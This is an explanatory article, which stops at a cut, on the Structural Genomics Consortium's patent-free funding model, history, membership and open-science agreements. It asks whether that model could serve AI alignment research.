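# The Structural Genomics Consortium's patent-free research model, and whether it could work for AI alignment

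## What is the Structural Genomics Consortium?

The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) is a charity through which drug companies, governments and foundations fund early-stage research on human proteins. Scientists at universities in several countries do the work and release the results for anyone to use. Neither the SGC nor its scientists patent the results, even though some of the companies funding the work are direct competitors. The SGC dates from 2003. Its backers first planned a programme in Oxford alone, according to a Wellcome Trust grant record in 360Giving's *Structural Genomics Consortium*. The proposal then grew to two sites, in Oxford and Toronto, which were to work out the structures of more than 350 human proteins and put them in a public database.

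### Proteins and why their shape matters

Proteins are molecules that carry out most of the functions of a living body. Haemoglobin carries oxygen in the blood, amylase digests starch, and keratin gives hair its structure. The human body has more than 20,000 different proteins, according to the Structural Genomics Consortium's *FAQ for Non-Scientists*, and genes contain the instructions for making them. Each protein is a long chain that folds into a particular shape, with pockets and ridges on its surface. Its function depends heavily on that shape, because it acts on other molecules by fitting against them.

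A protein structure is a three-dimensional map of the atoms in a folded protein. The classic way to get one is X-ray crystallography. Researchers make a large quantity of the protein, purify it, and try to crystallize it. They then fire X-rays through the crystal and calculate the positions of the atoms from how the rays scatter. Any of these steps can fail, and some proteins never form a usable crystal. The Structural Genomics Consortium says a new structure can cost up to a million dollars. Structural genomics, the field the consortium is named after, is the attempt to lower that cost by working through proteins systematically and in bulk. The finished maps go into the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that anyone can search for free.

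Drug makers want these maps because most medicines work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does. Aspirin, for instance, binds to and disables cyclooxygenase, a protein that produces the signals behind pain and swelling after an injury. Chemists can find such a molecule without knowing the protein's structure, by testing large numbers of molecules and modifying the ones that have an effect. But if they have the structure, they can see the pocket where the molecule binds and work out which changes would make it fit better.

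How much this helps is harder to pin down. The SGC's own estimate is that a structure can speed up the discovery of a medicine by 18 months or more. In Monash University's *Monash and partners to build new lab to fast-track drug invention*, a Professor Scanlon cites an analysis in which 65 per cent of the projects that had produced a drug candidate fit for human trials relied on structural information. Both figures come from organisations with structural biology to promote, and the second covers only projects that succeeded, so it can't show how often a project with a good structure failed anyway. The COVID-19 pandemic is a more concrete case. Subramanian, Satchell and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Structures, Enabling Discovery*, recount how David Veesler's group had published detailed structures of the virus's spike protein by February 2020, and credit such models with making the rapid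 design of vaccines and antivirals possible. (The centres they write about are a separate, US government programme which also gives its data away.)

### From target to medicine

A target is a protein that a drug might act on to treat a disease. At first, the link between the protein and the disease is usually a hypothesis. For example, patients may tend to carry an unusual version of the gene for the protein, or the protein may be more abundant in tumours than in healthy tissue. Neither observation shows that blocking the protein would help patients.

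Once a company has chosen a target protein, its chemists look for hits, which are small molecules that bind to it. Most hits bind weakly and also bind to other things. The chemists alter the best of them, round after round, until they have a molecule that binds tightly to the target, binds to few other proteins, reaches the right part of the body and stays there long enough to work. Safety tests in animals come next, followed by human trials. The trials normally begin with a small group to check for safety, go on to patients to see whether the drug does anything useful, and end with large comparisons against a placebo or an existing treatment. A regulator then decides whether the company may sell the drug. The process commonly takes more than a decade, and most molecules that enter human trials never reach the market.

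The SGC works at the early end of this sequence. Besides structures, its main product is the chemical probe, a small molecule that acts strongly and selectively on one protein in living cells. Researchers use probes to find out what a protein does. If they block a suspected target in diseased cells and nothing changes, the target looks less promising, and they learn this before anyone pays for a trial. A probe doesn't have to be suitable as a drug, so a molecule that the liver would destroy within minutes can still be a good probe in a dish of cells.

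### Patents, novelty and precompetitive research

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention. It normally lasts 20 years from the application date and applies only in the countries that granted it. In return, the owner has to publish how the invention works. Drug companies rely on patents more than most industries do, because trials are very expensive and copying the finished pill is cheap. They usually most want a patent on the compound itself, since it covers every use of that compound.

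*Are patents compatible with Open Science*, an opinion piece, lists novelty, inventive step and industrial applicability as the requirements for a patent. Novelty matters most for the SGC. An invention is new only if it was not already public when the inventor applied, so once a laboratory has published a molecule, nobody, including the laboratory, can patent the molecule itself. (The United States and some other countries allow inventors a grace period, typically a year, after their own publication.) Anyone can still patent a different molecule if it is new and not an obvious variation on the published one. In many countries, a new medical use of the published molecule can also be patented.

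According to the same opinion piece, researchers who are merely considering a patent often hold back their findings and delay publishing, because under the novelty test an early paper could destroy their claim. A patent on a research tool can also hinder people who only want to use the tool in an experiment. Lawyers call the ability to use a result or material without infringing anyone else's rights "freedom to operate". A company planning ten years of work on a particular protein would want to know at the start that it has this freedom.

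Rivals may be willing to do some of their research jointly because they expect to compete on later products and not on its results. This is called precompetitive research. The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) applies the term to its own structural and chemical biology. In making the case for its model, it argues that companies gain by sharing the cost and risk of exploring little-known proteins, by not repeating one another's work, and by seeing negative results that would otherwise go unpublished. Whether a piece of research is precompetitive depends on a company's business. A large company with dozens of drug projects may regard a probe for an obscure protein as shared groundwork, while a start-up built around that protein could see the same molecule as its product.

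### The SGC today

The most recent full description of the Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) is its June 2026 backgrounder, *About SGC*. At that time, the SGC had laboratories in Canada, the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom, Australia and Brazil, and supported over 250 scientists. It counted more than 4,000 protein structures in the public archive and more than 200 chemical probes developed with partners in industry and universities. Companies and academic groups had donated over 140 more probes. A quarter of the papers its scientists publish each year have industry collaborators.

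Older pages, some of them still online, give different numbers. The Structural Genomics Consortium's *About SGC* (2024) lists roughly 250 scientists in six major laboratories in Canada, the United States and Europe. The FAQ, which describes the SGC's 2020 to 2025 funding phase, gives a figure of about 200 people, including visitors and support staff.

The structure count is higher than the number of proteins solved, because researchers often solve the same protein several times with different molecules attached. Even if each of the roughly 340 probes, including donated ones, acted on a different protein, they would cover less than 2 per cent of the proteins in the human body.

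The SGC is now trying to close that gap. According to *About SGC*, an older SGC web page, it spent its first decade mainly on structures and its second on probes. It is devoting its third to Target 2035, an international effort that it leads. Structural Genomics Consortium (2026) gives the aim as a "pharmacological modulator", meaning a molecule that changes what a protein does, for every human protein by 2035, though the June backgrounder says "most human proteins". The old pace would be too slow for this, so the plan is to test thousands of proteins to see which small molecules bind to them, and to publish the data so that anyone can train machine-learning models to predict new hits. The SGC says that datasets of the necessary size and quality do not yet exist. Outside laboratories can send in purified proteins for screening and get back confirmed hits, on condition that the screening data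 become public.

### Who owns it, runs it and pays for it

The SGC is a company limited by guarantee, according to the Structural Genomics Consortium's *Legal Information*, and also a charity. A company of this type has no shareholders to pay profits to. The SGC's entry in the official register for England and Wales, the Charity Commission's *STRUCTURAL GENOMICS CONSORTIUM*, gives its registration date as 29 May 2003. The legal purposes listed there include publishing the results of its research for the public benefit. The entry does not mention patents; the no-patent rule is in a separate Open Science Policy, which the SGC adopted and its funders endorse.

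The SGC's head office is in Toronto, and its laboratories belong to universities. Structural Genomics Consortium's *Members & Technology Partners* gave the number of research sites as seven in April 2026. Each laboratory has a chief scientist, and Structural Genomics Consortium's *Governance* names five of them, at the University of Toronto, Goethe University Frankfurt, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, University College London and McGill University's Montreal Neurological Institute-Hospital. A university team that wants to join has to accept the SGC's terms for its SGC work. The London and Montreal teams did so in February 2022, when they adopted its "patent-free" model (Structural Genomics Consortium, 2022). Megan Maher leads the newest site, at the University of Melbourne. The SGC announced it on 23 September 2026 as its only site in Australasia, although the June backgrounder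 had already counted Australia among the SGC's countries. The Melbourne group's specialities include membrane proteins, which sit in cell membranes and are notoriously hard to work with (Structural Genomics Consortium, *SGC Melbourne*).

Chief executive Aled Edwards has led the SGC from the start. Scientific committees steer the laboratories' research, and the major funders have seats on the board of directors. Guy Rouleau, a neuroscientist who directs the Montreal institute, became chair in July 2026, after the SGC announced his appointment that April (Structural Genomics Consortium, 2026).

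A member is an organisation that pays the membership contribution and holds a board seat. In the 2020–2025 phase, the contribution was 5 million euros. In return, a member could nominate proteins for the SGC to work on, take part in joint probe projects, propose people for the board and scientific committees, and place its own scientists in the laboratories. It did not get ownership of anything. The SGC states that members receive no advance knowledge of results, though a company with its own scientists in the laboratories will presumably hear of some results early.

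Nine drug companies were members in that phase. By April 2026 the SGC listed six. Amgen, Janssen and Bristol Myers Squibb were funding it directly, while Pfizer, Novo Nordisk and AstraZeneca were contributing money and work through LIGAND-AI, a project with a grant from the Innovative Health Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and industry.

The charity itself is small and has no employees. Open Charities' *STRUCTURAL GENOMICS CONSORTIUM*, a copy of the register data, lists income of £4.7 million and spending of £5.1 million for the year to June 2025. Its income is erratic. It received £10.3 million in the year to June 2021 and almost nothing in the two years to June 2024, though it kept spending. It mainly makes grants to other institutions, which accounted for about four-fifths of its spending in the three years to June 2022. It does not let universities use the money for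 overheads, the general running costs that they usually take out of a research grant.

£5.1 million is about £20,000 for each of the 250 scientists, which would not cover a salary. Other money must therefore pay for much of the research, so the charity's accounts are a poor guide to the total cost. The SGC's scientists also win their own grants, and the projects that contribute to Target 2035 have support from the US National Institutes of Health, the Gates Foundation and the Michael J. Fox Foundation, among others.

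### The connection to AI alignment

An alignment technique is a method for making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, or for detecting when it does not. Examples include training a model on people's ratings of its answers and inspecting its internal workings for signs of deception. AI companies compete with each other, as drug companies do, and the others may need a technique that one of them patents or keeps secret. The SGC is a possible model for sharing these techniques because it has persuaded competitors to pay jointly for research that none of them will own.

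## Why did rival drug companies agree to fund it?

Several drug companies helped plan the SGC, but only GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) put money in when it launched in 2003, and GSK paid about 8 per cent of the budget. A British charity and four Canadian public funders paid the rest. Other companies joined from 2007, after the laboratories had met their first target.

### The SNP Consortium

The planners had a recent success to copy. In April 1999, ten large drug companies and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, launched the SNP Consortium. SNPs, or single nucleotide polymorphisms, are places where people's DNA differs by a single chemical letter, and researchers use them as markers in searching for genes that contribute to a disease. The companies put in $25 million and Wellcome $20 million, according to California Healthline's *HUMAN GENOME*, a digest of newspaper reports from the launch.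 The digest also cites a Washington Post report that the companies partly wanted to stop young biotechnology firms, such as Celera Genomics, from patenting important variants and locking out competitors.

Edwards recalls in *How did the SGC get formed?* (2013) that the SNP Consortium's goal was 300,000 SNPs for about £30 million. It released its data every quarter and later every month, and after two years it had put 1.8 million SNPs in the public domain. This showed that rivals would pay jointly for data that none of them would own, but not that protein structures could be produced in the same way. Sequencing machines can find SNPs in bulk, whereas a human protein often needs weeks of individual attention before it will crystallize.

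### From an idea in 1999 to a launch in 2003

In 1999 Rob Cooke of Glaxo Wellcome (now part of GSK) asked his counterparts at other drug companies whether a similar consortium for protein structures would be worth setting up. They worked out some possible business models, and in 2000 they joined forces with Wellcome.

Wellcome had its own reasons to be interested. The Human Genome Project, which it had helped to fund, was finding thousands of genes whose proteins nobody understood. In *A conversation with Aled Edwards*, an interview with Donner, Edwards explains that Wellcome was also helping to build a synchrotron, a machine that produces the very intense X-rays used in crystallography, and wanted research to develop around it.

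Alan Williamson, a former Merck research strategist who had helped form the SNP Consortium, was brought in to help write a business plan. By 2002 the plan had enough support for a heads-of-terms agreement, which outlines a deal before a binding contract is signed. The group also began looking for a chief executive. Edwards does not list the companies that took part in these talks.

Many companies joined the early discussions, but enthusiasm had waned by the time there was an agreement to sign in 2003, and only GSK committed money, according to *The launch of the SGC* (Edwards, 2013). Edwards hints that the fall in the stock market since 1999 was the reason. He had asked for a second laboratory in Toronto when he interviewed for the job, which brought in the Canadian funders. By his account, the backers committed about $100 million to a project with one employee and no laboratories.

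According to SGC's launch announcement, *UK-Canadian consortium commits $95-m to international health research project* (2003), Wellcome promised £18 million and GSK £3 million, together worth C$52.2 million. Genome Canada and an Ontario government research fund each promised C$15 million, the Ontario Innovation Trust C$7.2 million, and the Canadian Institutes of Health Research C$6 million. GSK's share was about C$7.5 million of the C$95 million total, compared with nearly C$45 million from Wellcome.

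Edwards writes that there would have been no SGC without GSK. The reason seems to be that the other funders had signed up to the idea of a public-private partnership and needed at least one company in it, since the amount GSK contributed can't explain why it was essential.

### What a company stood to gain

In 2003, GSK research executive Drake Eggleston publicly explained the company's support by saying that the partnership would get structures to scientists faster and that structures help in finding drugs. Later accounts, mostly by people at the SGC, give more specific reasons.

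One reason was that the companies were duplicating each other's work. They often pursue the same proteins because they read the same research on disease, and each used to solve the structures for itself and keep them private. Edwards told Donner that Cooke's idea was to pool that effort. *Structural genomics, the practical way*, a 2006 article by the SGC's Oxford scientists in European Pharmaceutical Review, gives some evidence of the duplication. It lists three proteins whose structures the Oxford group had solved and companies had evidently solved already, because the companies deposited their own versions in the public archive at around the same time. At least one company had therefore paid for each of those structures and kept it private. The examples don't show how often several companies had paid for the same one.

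A made-up example shows how much sharing could save. Suppose five companies each want 20 protein structures, about as many as the biggest drug companies managed in a year around 2000, according to MIT Technology Review's *Rewriting Life*. Suppose also that each structure costs US$150,000 including equipment, the figure on SGC slides from 2010. A company working alone would spend $3 million. The table shows what each company would spend if the five split the total cost equally, depending on how much their lists overlap.

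| How far the five lists overlap | Different structures needed | Cost per company, alone | Cost per company, shared | Shared, with outside funders paying 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 proteins are the same | 20 | $3.0 million | $0.6 million | $0.06 million |
| 8 are the same, 12 differ | 68 | $3.0 million | $2.04 million | $0.2 million |
| None are the same | 100 | $3.0 million | $3.0 million | $0.3 million |

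If the lists are identical, sharing cuts the cost by four-fifths. If the companies have only 8 proteins in common, it cuts the cost by about a third, and each company has to let its rivals see the other 12 structures. With no overlap, it saves nothing. But if outside funders pay nine-tenths of the bill, every company saves a lot of money even when the lists have nothing in common. So the public and charitable money probably mattered more to the companies than avoiding duplicated work.

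GSK's actual position was close to the last column, except that it was the only company paying. At US$125,000 per structure, a figure reported in 2007, its C$7.5 million would have bought about 50 structures. The SGC released several hundred in its first phase. GSK would have broken even if it had otherwise needed to solve about 50 of them itself at the same price. Solving that many takes a large company two or three years.

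Edwards has made a more general version of this argument. In 2014 he told Donner that a company could spend a dollar internally and get a dollar of research, or spend it through the SGC and its collaborators and get ten dollars' worth or more. This is believable as a statement about pooled budgets. The SGC had 13 members at the time, so if they had all paid equally, each member's dollar would have been matched by twelve from the others. In the first phase, GSK's dollar was matched by more than that. But the ratio includes everything the money buys, even structures of proteins that a particular company has no interest in. It also assumes that a public structure is worth as much to the company as a private one, which isn't true for a company that values its head start.

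The companies also had reason to worry that someone else would patent the structures. In 2000 several start-ups were planning to determine structures in bulk, sell access to subscribers and patent what they found, according to The New York Times' *The Next Chapter in the Book of Life*. One of them, Structural GenomiX, expected to spend between $100 million and $500 million on 5,000 proteins. The president of another, GeneFormatics, said, "We want to lock up as much of that proteome as we can." (The proteome is the full set of an organism's proteins.) A drug company might have had to pay a start-up for the shape of a protein it was already working on. Publishing the structure first would prevent that and leave the company free to patent its own drugs.

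It was unclear how strong such patents would be. The US patent office had begun to grant patents on the atomic coordinates of a protein in computer-readable form, but its new guidelines made a patent unlikely unless the applicant knew what the protein did. Researchers and funders in the field were still worried. *Structural genomics and the organisation of open science* (Sá and Tamtik, 2011) describes the voluntary principles they agreed on at a 2001 meeting in Airlie, Virginia. They objected to patents based on coordinates alone, but they still let laboratories hold back supporting data for up to six months while considering whether to file a patent, a delay the SGC did not allow.

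It is hard to say how much the patent threat influenced the companies that planned the SGC. It was an acknowledged motive for the SNP Consortium, and many of the same considerations applied. But the threat may have looked smaller by 2003, because guidelines were tighter and start-ups could raise much less money. That could be another reason enthusiasm faded, although Edwards mentions only the stock market.

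Companies that wanted a large supply of human protein structures had to help pay for it, because governments were spending heavily on protein structures but not mainly on human ones. The first phase of the main American programme, the Protein Structure Initiative, put about $341 million into nine centres, by Sá and Tamtik's count, but it aimed to sample as many kinds of protein shape as possible, whether or not they mattered to medicine. Lee, Atienza-Herrero and colleagues (2009) point out in *SGC* that most of the early programmes concentrated on bacteria and similar organisms, and human proteins are harder to produce in a usable form. University laboratories had little reason to fill the gap, because solving structures one after another tests no hypothesis and earned little scientific credit. In return for their funding, the companies got a say in which proteins the SGC worked on, which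 Sá and Tamtik consider the real basis of their involvement.

The last reason is that forgoing patents makes it easier for companies to work with university scientists. A university usually owns what its scientists invent, and its technology transfer office negotiates with any company that wants to use the invention or work with the inventor. Lee, who worked at the SGC, writes in *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way to Accelerate Drug Discovery* (2015) that companies typically budget hundreds of thousands of dollars to fund and manage a single collaboration. If neither side can patent the results, there is much less to negotiate. In 2014, Edwards listed the absence of technology transfer offices among the SGC's attractions. This probably explains why later members joined better than it explains GSK's decision in 2003. Lee writes that the savings from shared costs and risks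 were clear from the outset, but that people had not appreciated how warmly academic scientists would respond.

Edwards recalled for Donner three arguments made by companies that stayed out: that consortia involving academics never succeed, that a company's own structural biologists could solve any protein without help, and that a donation to the public good would mainly help competitors. He accepted that the second was true and that the third had some merit. The SGC could test the first through its own results.

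### The first 350 structures

The SGC's original goal was to solve the structures of 350 human proteins by the middle of 2007. The proteins had to come from a list supplied by the funders, so the SGC could not simply pick the easiest ones in the body. But the list had about 2,000 proteins, linked to conditions such as cancer, diabetes and malaria, according to Research Money's *Ontario government announces $15 million for Structural Genomics Consortium*, a trade report from 2007. The scientists needed to succeed with fewer than one in five. In Oxford they chose about 1,000 proteins and hoped to solve roughly 180. If a protein did not crystallize, they could move on to another.

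Setting up the laboratories took about a year, and production began in July 2004. A third laboratory, at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, joined later. Swedish money raised the budget to C$115 million, and the goal rose to more than 380 structures. The SGC had released its first 50 structures by May 2005, two months early, according to SGC's *Structural Genomics Consortium Celebrates First Anniversary with 50 New Protein Structures* (2005). By July 2006 it had released more than 250 and had supplied 30 per cent of that year's new human structures in the public archive. It reached its 375th on 2 March 2007, according to SGC's *Unique public-private research partnership leads world in determining 3D structure of proteins* (2007).

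Sources disagree about the final total. One count is 392 human protein structures, while Edwards told Donner it was 465 structures, without saying what that included. Most likely, 392 covers only the human proteins that counted towards the goal, and 465 adds proteins from the malaria parasite and repeat structures of the same protein. The SGC was certainly producing both. By 2009 it had released over 800 structures, of which Lee and colleagues describe just over 700 as "novel and unique", and more than 70 of its structures came from parasites. Both totals exceed the original goal of 350, but the lower one exceeds the revised goal by only about a dozen.

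The cost per structure is equally uncertain. Research Money gives US$125,000. The Oxford scientists put theirs at about £125,000, which was well over US$200,000 at the time. Dividing the C$115 million budget by 375 structures gives about C$307,000 each, presumably because the budget also paid for equipping empty laboratories and for work that didn't produce a structure. The break-even estimate for GSK depends on these figures. If a structure actually cost twice as much, GSK needed only half as many useful ones to recover its money.

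GSK's competitors Novartis and Merck joined in the second phase, which began in July 2007. The three companies were among 13 funders that together promised more than $105 million, according to Research Money's *Structural Genomics Consortium funding announced*. The companies did not disclose what they paid, but the published contributions from Wellcome and the Canadian funders add up to about $80 million, so the companies and four Swedish organisations together supplied only about a quarter. By 2007, a company deciding whether to join could look at several hundred finished structures. Smith also reports in *Wiki Science* that about nine in ten drug candidates were failing in human trials, and that the companies hoped better knowledge of proteins would help them choose which ones to test.

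Private sources did not provide most of the new money until the third phase, which began in 2011. Eli Lilly and Pfizer joined that year, and the four companies then taking part also promised in-kind help worth more than £5.7 million, mainly from their chemists, according to the University of Oxford. By 2014, nine drug companies were members.

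## What does the no-patent rule forbid and allow?

SGC members may still patent their own research, even when it starts from an SGC result. Much of the no-patent rule's detail therefore concerns the boundary between SGC work and company work. The SGC's two-page *Open Science Policy* sets out the rule for its own scientists. Separate agreements extend the rule to people who receive compounds from the SGC, send it proteins or contribute chemistry.

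Edwards (2013) explained the reasoning behind the rule in *Why put science in the public domain?*. In the late 1990s, he wrote, others had tried patenting each discovery and charging for it, which had done little to improve drug discovery. The SGC would explore neglected proteins and give away what it found, on the hypothesis that people would take up free knowledge faster.

### The Open Science Policy

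Every new SGC project must aim to put knowledge or reagents (materials for experiments) into the public domain. When a project starts, the SGC and its collaborators must announce it on the SGC's website, with its general aims and the outputs they expect to release. They therefore commit themselves before anyone knows whether the results will be valuable. A partner who discovers halfway through that a compound looks like a promising drug would struggle to argue that it was never part of the deal.

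The SGC and its scientists may not file any form of patent application on a project's outputs. This rules out even a defensive patent, which its owner gets only to stop others from patenting the same thing, and then lets everyone use. They also may not let a collaborator restrict the use of the outputs in research.

The policy is slightly inconsistent about collaborators. Its opening requires them to commit to release "without restriction on use", but the later clause mentions only research use. A company that held a patent but allowed all research use would satisfy the later clause but arguably not the opening. Still, the policy is stricter than the version online in August 2017, under which the SGC would only "seek the same commitment" from collaborators.

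The rule applies to all of a scientist's research projects, whoever pays for them, for as long as the scientist holds an SGC post, uses the SGC's name or receives its money. Otherwise a chemist could move a promising molecule to a different grant and patent it there. A scientist who wants an exception must ask the board of directors, or a committee it appoints, in advance. If the answer is no, the scientist must decline the project or resign from the SGC and give up its funding. The policy contains no criteria for granting an exception. Since the major funders have seats on the board, the companies would have a say in any decision to relax the rule.

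Outside SGC projects, the policy restricts only the SGC's own scientists. Members, universities, collaborators and outsiders all have the same right to patent what they invent in their own work, including work that uses the SGC's published data and materials. A drug company could hardly have joined otherwise, because it would have risked its patents every time one of its chemists looked at an SGC structure.

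The board is supposed to review the policy every four years. The copy on the Frankfurt laboratory's website lists its last review as June 2020 and its next as June 2024, and no later version appears to be public. SGC terms dated June 2026 still contain the two main commitments, to release results and not to patent them, but the board may have changed other clauses.

### When results have to come out

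The policy sets no deadline for the Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) to disclose its outputs. Once it has disclosed one, it must "promptly" release the data behind it. On its website, the SGC promises release "as rapidly as possible".

Because the SGC doesn't file patents, its main protection against others patenting its molecules is to publish quickly. Until it publishes a molecule, an outsider who finds the same one independently can apply for a patent on it, and the SGC will have no application of its own to rely on.

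SGC's terms for outside laboratories that send in proteins for screening do set definite time limits. These limits are looser in the 2026 *Protein Submission Terms and Conditions* than in the 2024 version.

| | December 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may see the results before the public | The laboratory that sent the protein, and SGC partners if it agrees | The laboratory and SGC partners, including members |
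| Longest delay if nothing further is planned | 3 months, or 6 if partners are considering the results | 9 months |
| Longest delay if the results go into a machine-learning contest | 12 months | No fixed limit |
| Longest delay if a collaboration follows | 30 months | No fixed limit |
| Licence on release | Creative Commons Attribution, which allows any use with credit, or similar | Open-access terms of the SGC's choosing |

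The contests are a good reason for some secrecy, because teams compete to predict which molecules will bind to a protein, and the organisers can't test them fairly if the answers are already public. The delay for collaborations is harder to reconcile with open science, since it lets the partners improve a hit before anyone else can see it. Under both versions, the SGC and the laboratory promise not to patent the screening results, including the structures of any hits.

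The 2026 terms also seem to conflict with the SGC's earlier statement that members receive no advance knowledge of results. A member can now learn up to nine months before competitors outside the SGC that a molecule binds to a little-known protein. The member must keep this confidential and may use it only to consider a contest or a collaboration. But if it gave the protein higher priority in its own research, nobody else would probably find out.

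The terms contain one exception to the no-patent rule. A laboratory can let the SGC pass its protein to partners that make antibodies or other reagents from it. Those partners own what they make, along with any patent rights, and may sell it.

### Sending out compounds in trust

Scientists who want a compound from another laboratory usually have to sign a material transfer agreement. *Use and Misuse of Material Transfer Agreements* (Bubela, Guebert and Mishra, 2015) describes it as an enforceable contract that sets the terms on which others may obtain and use a material. Even the standard version that many universities accept, the Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement, prohibits commercial use, according to *OpenMTA, a paradigm shift in exchanging biological material* (Vavitsas, 2018). A university may sign thousands of material transfer agreements a year. Each takes a few weeks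 on average, and some take months or years, according to *A trust approach for sharing research reagents* (Edwards, Morgan and colleagues, 2017).

From about 2012, the SGC sent out thousands of reagents without negotiation, under a short contract that recipients accepted by clicking a button. In 2017 it introduced a replacement, the Open Science Trust Agreement, which it had developed with students on a law course at the University of Toronto. Recipients still accept it with a click, but its legal basis is now a trust, in which one person (the trustee) controls property and has to use it for the benefit of others. The scientist who orders a compound becomes its trustee, and the beneficiaries are the SGC and its members, other researchers, and members of the public whose health might improve.

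SGC's *Frankfurt chemical probe requests* contains the current text of the trust agreement. Recipients promise not to patent the compound or its uses, and not to let their institutions do so. They may pass the compound on, which ordinary agreements generally forbid, but only to someone who has also accepted the agreement. They must credit the SGC in publications, must not give the compound to humans, and take on the risks of handling it. None of these promises covers derivatives, the new molecules that recipients make by modifying the compound.

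If a recipient makes an invention relating to the compound itself, the SGC and its members automatically receive a free, permanent licence to use the invention. The SGC may pass this licence on to other researchers, who don't receive one automatically.

The SGC has dropped one of the original obligations. An earlier SGC text required recipients to publish their results in open-access journals and put the underlying data in a public archive. Edwards and colleagues listed this among the main differences from an ordinary agreement. The current text only encourages publication, and the SGC's summary calls it "not an obligation", although the SGC's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the agreement still lists it as an obligation. The SGC doesn't explain the change. Company scientists often can't publish what they are working on, so they may have found the old version impossible to accept. Under the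 current text, a company can order a probe, find that blocking the protein does nothing useful, and keep this to itself. The compound remains open, but the SGC can no longer count on recipients to share negative results, even though it gives such sharing as a reason for working openly.

### What happens if someone breaks the agreement

The beneficiaries of a trust can normally go to court if the trustee breaks its terms. Edwards and colleagues accepted that this was possible in theory but did not intend it to happen. They expected researchers to police each other instead. They drew on the legal scholar Robert Ellickson's study of ranchers in Shasta County, California, which found that the ranchers settled disputes over straying cattle by informal rules rather than the law. They argued that scientists also depend on one another and can shut an offender out of conferences or withhold credit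 in papers.

This was a prediction, and Edwards and colleagues offered no evidence from the SGC's own recipients. It is plausible for academics who need the goodwill of their field, but less convincing for a company with a valuable patent at stake, which may not care much about conference invitations. The agreement sets no specific penalty, though the SGC gives an email address for reporting misuse.

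The promise about institutions may also be weak, because the university usually owns the invention. A professor who clicks "I accept" may be promising something that only the university can deliver. The SGC leaves it to recipients to check that their institution's rules allow them to accept.

A larger gap is that the agreement binds only people who accept it. Once the SGC has published a compound's structure, a competent chemist can make the compound without ordering it. That chemist hasn't accepted the agreement, and in many countries could apply for a patent on a new medical use of the compound.

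### The line between an open compound and a patentable one

The terms for Open Chemistry Networks draw this line more precisely than the policy or the trust agreement. *Target 2035* (Müller, Ackloo and colleagues, 2021) describes the scheme as a way for outside chemists, including students, to help create probes. The chemists contribute compounds, ideas or laboratory time without payment, and the SGC's network tests the compounds and publishes the results.

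Under the SGC's terms, anything a chemist posts or sends in for a project becomes free for everyone to use for any purpose, even if the chemist invented it years earlier. The chemist gives up ownership, promises not to patent it, and agrees to withdraw or narrow any existing patent application that covers it, as far as is reasonable. In case a court finds that a right has survived, the chemist also licenses it to all users and promises not to enforce it.

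Participants can't patent uses for another participant's compound, mixtures that contain it, ways of making it, or the intermediate chemicals formed in the process. Any of these patents could stop people from making or using a compound that is supposed to be free. Participants can patent a new compound made by changing the structure of the original, as long as they don't contribute the new compound to a project.

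These terms also have stronger enforcement than the trust agreement. Anyone who breaks them automatically loses the right to use the shared material, and other participants can enforce most of the important promises themselves. If a user sues a contributor for infringing a patent, the contributor's promises to that user are suspended, so the contributor can sue back.

### Following one compound

Suppose an SGC chemist makes compound A, which blocks a little-known protein, and a drug company later modifies A to make compound B. The table shows who could patent what at each step.

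| Step | What the rules allow |
|---|---|
| The SGC announces a project on the protein. | SGC scientists may not patent anything the project produces. Companies outside the project may study the same protein and patent what they find. |
| The chemist makes A but has not yet published it. | The SGC may not patent A. An outsider who finds A independently and applies first may be able to. |
| The SGC publishes A. | Nobody else can patent A itself. Some countries give the inventors a grace period, but the policy forbids them to use it. |
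| A university laboratory orders A from the SGC and discovers that it reduces scarring in lung tissue. | The laboratory may not patent this use. |
| Another laboratory makes its own supply of A and discovers the lung effect first. | This laboratory never accepted the trust agreement. In many countries it can apply for a patent on the use. |
| A company modifies A in its own laboratories and gets B, which lasts longer in the body. | The company may patent B, its uses and the method of making it, if B is new and not an obvious variation on A. |
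| The company makes B in a joint project with SGC scientists instead. | The SGC scientists may not patent B, and the company has to agree to its release. |

The last two rows involve the same molecule and differ only in the project. A company therefore has a reason to stop collaborating once a compound starts to look like a drug, and to do the rest of the chemistry itself. The rule permits this, and the SGC's division of labour with industry depends on it.

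The company's patent on B could claim a whole family of related molecules, as drug patents often do, but a valid claim would have to leave out A because A is already public. A patent on treating lung scarring with any molecule that blocks the protein would cover a use of A. If the company had ordered A from the SGC, seeking that patent would apparently break the trust agreement.

Open release also makes it harder for the company to patent a modified version of A. The more the SGC publishes about A and its close relatives, the easier it is for a patent office to call a small change obvious, so the company may have to change A more than it would have if A had stayed secret. This doesn't seem to prevent patenting in general, since *Open Science Meets Stem Cells* reports more than 100 patents on other molecules aimed at the same protein family as JQ1, an openly shared probe.

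### Keeping the patent but licensing it freely

A company could instead patent compound A and let anyone use it for research. Boehringer Ingelheim does something similar through opnMe, a website where researchers can order some of its compounds for free. Companies have also donated their own probes through the SGC.

This approach has two advantages. First, if A itself turned out to be a good medicine, the owner would have a patent to protect the money spent on human trials. Under the SGC's rule, A has no patent, so a company would probably have to develop something like B to justify that expense. Second, a patent applies to everyone in the countries where it is in force, including the laboratory in the table that made its own supply of A, while the trust agreement binds only the people who accept it. The owner could therefore license A on the condition that nobody restricts its uses, much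 as some open-source licences use copyright to keep code open.

The disadvantages appear when someone wants to sell a product. A research licence doesn't normally include the right to sell anything, and if the patent claims a family of molecules around A, it may cover B as well. The company that made B would then need permission to market it from the patent's owner, which could be a direct competitor. The owner also has to keep A secret until it has applied for the patent, and pay fees in every country where it wants protection.

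There is some evidence that legal conditions put researchers off using a compound. *Donated chemical probes for open science* cites earlier work on nuclear hormone receptors, a family of proteins that includes the oestrogen and testosterone receptors. In that work, compounds with any legal restrictions on access appeared significantly less often in later papers. This suggests that contracts and paperwork are more of a deterrent than patents. If a company kept its patent but shipped the compound as easily as the SGC does, researchers might use it just as much.

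The case against patents is stronger when several competitors pay for the same research. If they patented a result, they would have to decide who owned the patent, who paid for it and who could license it. Each would also have to trust the owner not to sell the patent or change the terms for later users.

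## How are chemical probes made, checked and released?

The SGC began making chemical probes because most research on human proteins concerned a small minority of them. Its leaders suspected that biologists chose which proteins to study partly based on the tools they had, and that more biologists would study neglected proteins if they had good tools for doing so.

### Why research stays on familiar proteins

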